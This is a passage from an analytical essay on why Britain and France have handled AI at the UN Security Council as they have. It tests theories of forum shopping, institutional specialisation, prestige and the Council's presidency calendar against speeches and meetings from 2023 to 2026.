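Governments that dislike one institution's rules can take an issue to another, which scholars call forum shopping. *Contested Multilateralism*, a 2014 paper by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, sets out two ways governments can use this to challenge an institution. They may move an issue to an existing body whose mandate and voting rules suit them better, or set up a new one.

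Britain and France have a motive for the first of these. In the Council they have a veto and, by custom, an advantage in drafting, while at a summit in New Delhi, or at the next one in Geneva, each is one guest among eighty or more. As other countries take over hosting the summits, the Council should become more attractive to Britain and France.

France's meeting of September 2026 is the best evidence for this. Seven months after New Delhi, France brought the heads of AI companies to speak with Council members about frontier models. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely meet with governments to discuss existential risk. That is true of the Council, but on the second day at Bletchley, governments and AI companies had already met to discuss testing frontier models.

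Some of what the executives said would also have suited a summit. According to Xinhua, Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This is close to the safety frameworks that companies had promised at the Seoul summit.

But the request column of the table almost rules out this reading. In more than three years, neither government is known to have asked the Council for a resolution, a presidential statement or a permanent body on AI. They also took up none of the suitable ideas that others put to them, which were a working group in 2023, Council-backed norms in 2024, and an annual session and regular briefings in 2025. In 2026 Barrot wanted countries to write common rules "within the UN", but no report suggests that he meant the Security Council.

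The French presidency's statement on terrorism is hardly a counterexample. According to Global Issues, the talks on it were tense over which groups to name as well as over technology. A passage on technology in a statement on terrorism would not duplicate a summit on civil AI.

A defender of the competition reading could reply that Britain and France held back because Russia, and later the United States, would have blocked any text. That may well explain why they never tabled a resolution, but not why they ignored the idea of an annual session, since the Council can meet every year without adopting anything a permanent member could veto.

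Morse and Keohane's argument works better for a contest between the summits and the UN, in which the Security Council would play no part. Britain started a new series of summits in 2023 while Guterres was proposing a universal UN body, and this could be seen as a challenge to the UN. The last column of the table is consistent with that reading, since Britain never asked for the scientific panel or the dialogue in the recorded speeches, while France asked for both. Still, Britain accepted both when it joined the Global Digital Compact.

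### The case for separate tracks

In *A Theory of Emerging Order Within Institutional Complexes*, also from 2014, Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued that institutions with overlapping tasks tend to specialise when they share many members. Those members want to keep the benefits of each institution and would lose if the institutions undercut each other. Britain and France fit this description, since both have permanent seats in the Council and each hosted a summit, which gives a reason to expect a division of labour between the Council and the summits.

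Peacekeeping is the strongest evidence. France mentioned it in every speech in the table up to September 2025, and so did Britain, if Woodward's concept note for the first meeting is counted. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention it. The Council can also act on peacekeeping without writing rules for AI, because it already sends out the missions and sets their mandates.

Research on the Council supports the idea that it has work of its own. The Stimson Center lists a debate on cybersecurity in June 2024 and informal meetings on commercial spyware and on ransomware attacks against medical facilities. These all concern harm that people do with technology, not how a company should test a chatbot. Stimson also thinks AI can help with the Council's existing mandates, for example by improving the protection of civilians. Security Council Report and *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 report on the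 Council from the Center on International Cooperation, both approach AI through its connection with armed conflict.

Weapons fit the idea of a separate Council track less well than one might expect. Both governments have discussed military AI in the Council, but they have sent the work on it to Geneva, the General Assembly and REAIM. Any separate track in the Council is therefore narrow, covering mostly the UN's own missions and the disinformation that endangers them. France also connected weapons to the summit track in February 2025, when it launched a declaration on them alongside a civil summit.

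The meeting of 23 September 2026 is the strongest evidence against this reading. France chose frontier AI as the subject, and loss of human control was among the main dangers discussed. Miliband's speech, as Shang and Tan summarised it, would have suited the Bletchley summit.

One can defend the reading by arguing that a model nobody can control is a threat to peace and so belongs on the Council's track. That argument is reasonable, but if the Council's track includes any civil model that is dangerous enough, it also includes the main subject of the Bletchley summit, and the two tracks are no longer separate.

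In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp expected AI governance to remain scattered for some time, and advised watching whether its institutions were organising themselves or were simply inadequate. France gave the Council a clear and limited role in September 2025, then took it well beyond that role a year later. This may have been a division of labour adjusting to new dangers, or there may never have been a firm division.

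### Prestige

Perhaps neither government has a theory of institutions, and both simply like to be seen leading on an important technology. British speeches give this reading some support. Cleverly mentioned the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Christopher Strachey. Kariuki told the Council that two Nobel prizes had gone to AI innovators, "both to British scientists". Lammy, in the United Nations transcript, boasted of the size of Britain's institute.

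Britain also cares a lot about having convened the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023. All four of its later speeches up to September 2025, beginning with Woodifield's in December 2023, recalled that meeting, but only two mentioned the summit series Britain had started at Bletchley. This counts against the reading that Britain uses the Council to promote its summits.

Prestige would explain why Britain never pressed for a text, since holding the first meeting is an achievement even if nothing comes of it. Every country that holds the Council presidency wants a few prestigious meetings. Security Council Report called the December 2024 briefing one of the "signature events" of the American presidency.

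This reading explains other things badly. The Bletchley summit was Britain's most prestigious contribution to AI governance, yet British speakers did not name it in the Council in 2025. Labour ministers' reluctance to promote Sunak's summit would not explain the omission, because they promoted the Council meeting held under his government. France also did not send a minister to the open debate of September 2025, as a country seeking status would have done.

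### The presidency calendar

Chance also played a part. Each country presided over the Council three times between July 2023 and September 2026. Britain held a meeting on AI in one of its three months, and France did so in two, counting the informal meeting it organised with Greece and South Korea.

Britain's turn as Council president in July 2023 happened to fall between the announcement of its summit and the summit itself. France's turn in April 2025 came two months after the Paris summit, and its turn in September 2026 included the week when ministers gather in New York anyway. If the alphabetical rotation had given Britain the presidency a few months earlier, there might have been no British meeting on AI before Bletchley, and the support reading would have lost one of its best pieces of evidence.

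However, the calendar does not explain how governments use the opportunities it gives them. Britain also presided over the Council in November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, and in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, but held no meeting on AI in either month. It could have called an Arria-formula meeting at any time, but it was not a host of either one in the table.

### What the two governments have agreed with each other

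Britain and France cooperate directly on AI. In February 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute and Inria, the French national research institute for computing, announced a partnership on AI safety. In July 2025, when Starmer hosted Macron for a bilateral summit, the British government said the two countries would use AI to develop algorithms for coordinated strikes by missiles and drones.

The 2024 partnership covers the same kind of work as the Bletchley summit. The 2025 plan concerns weapons, which the summits' main declarations do not cover. The two governments did not need the Council for either. Britain had not joined France's declaration on human control of weapons five months before the plan, so the two governments apparently found it easier to develop military AI together than to sign the same text about its limits.

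Such cooperation makes a general British-French rivalry over AI less likely. It also makes their separate actions in the Council harder to explain by a lack of contact. They have not convened a Council meeting on AI together.
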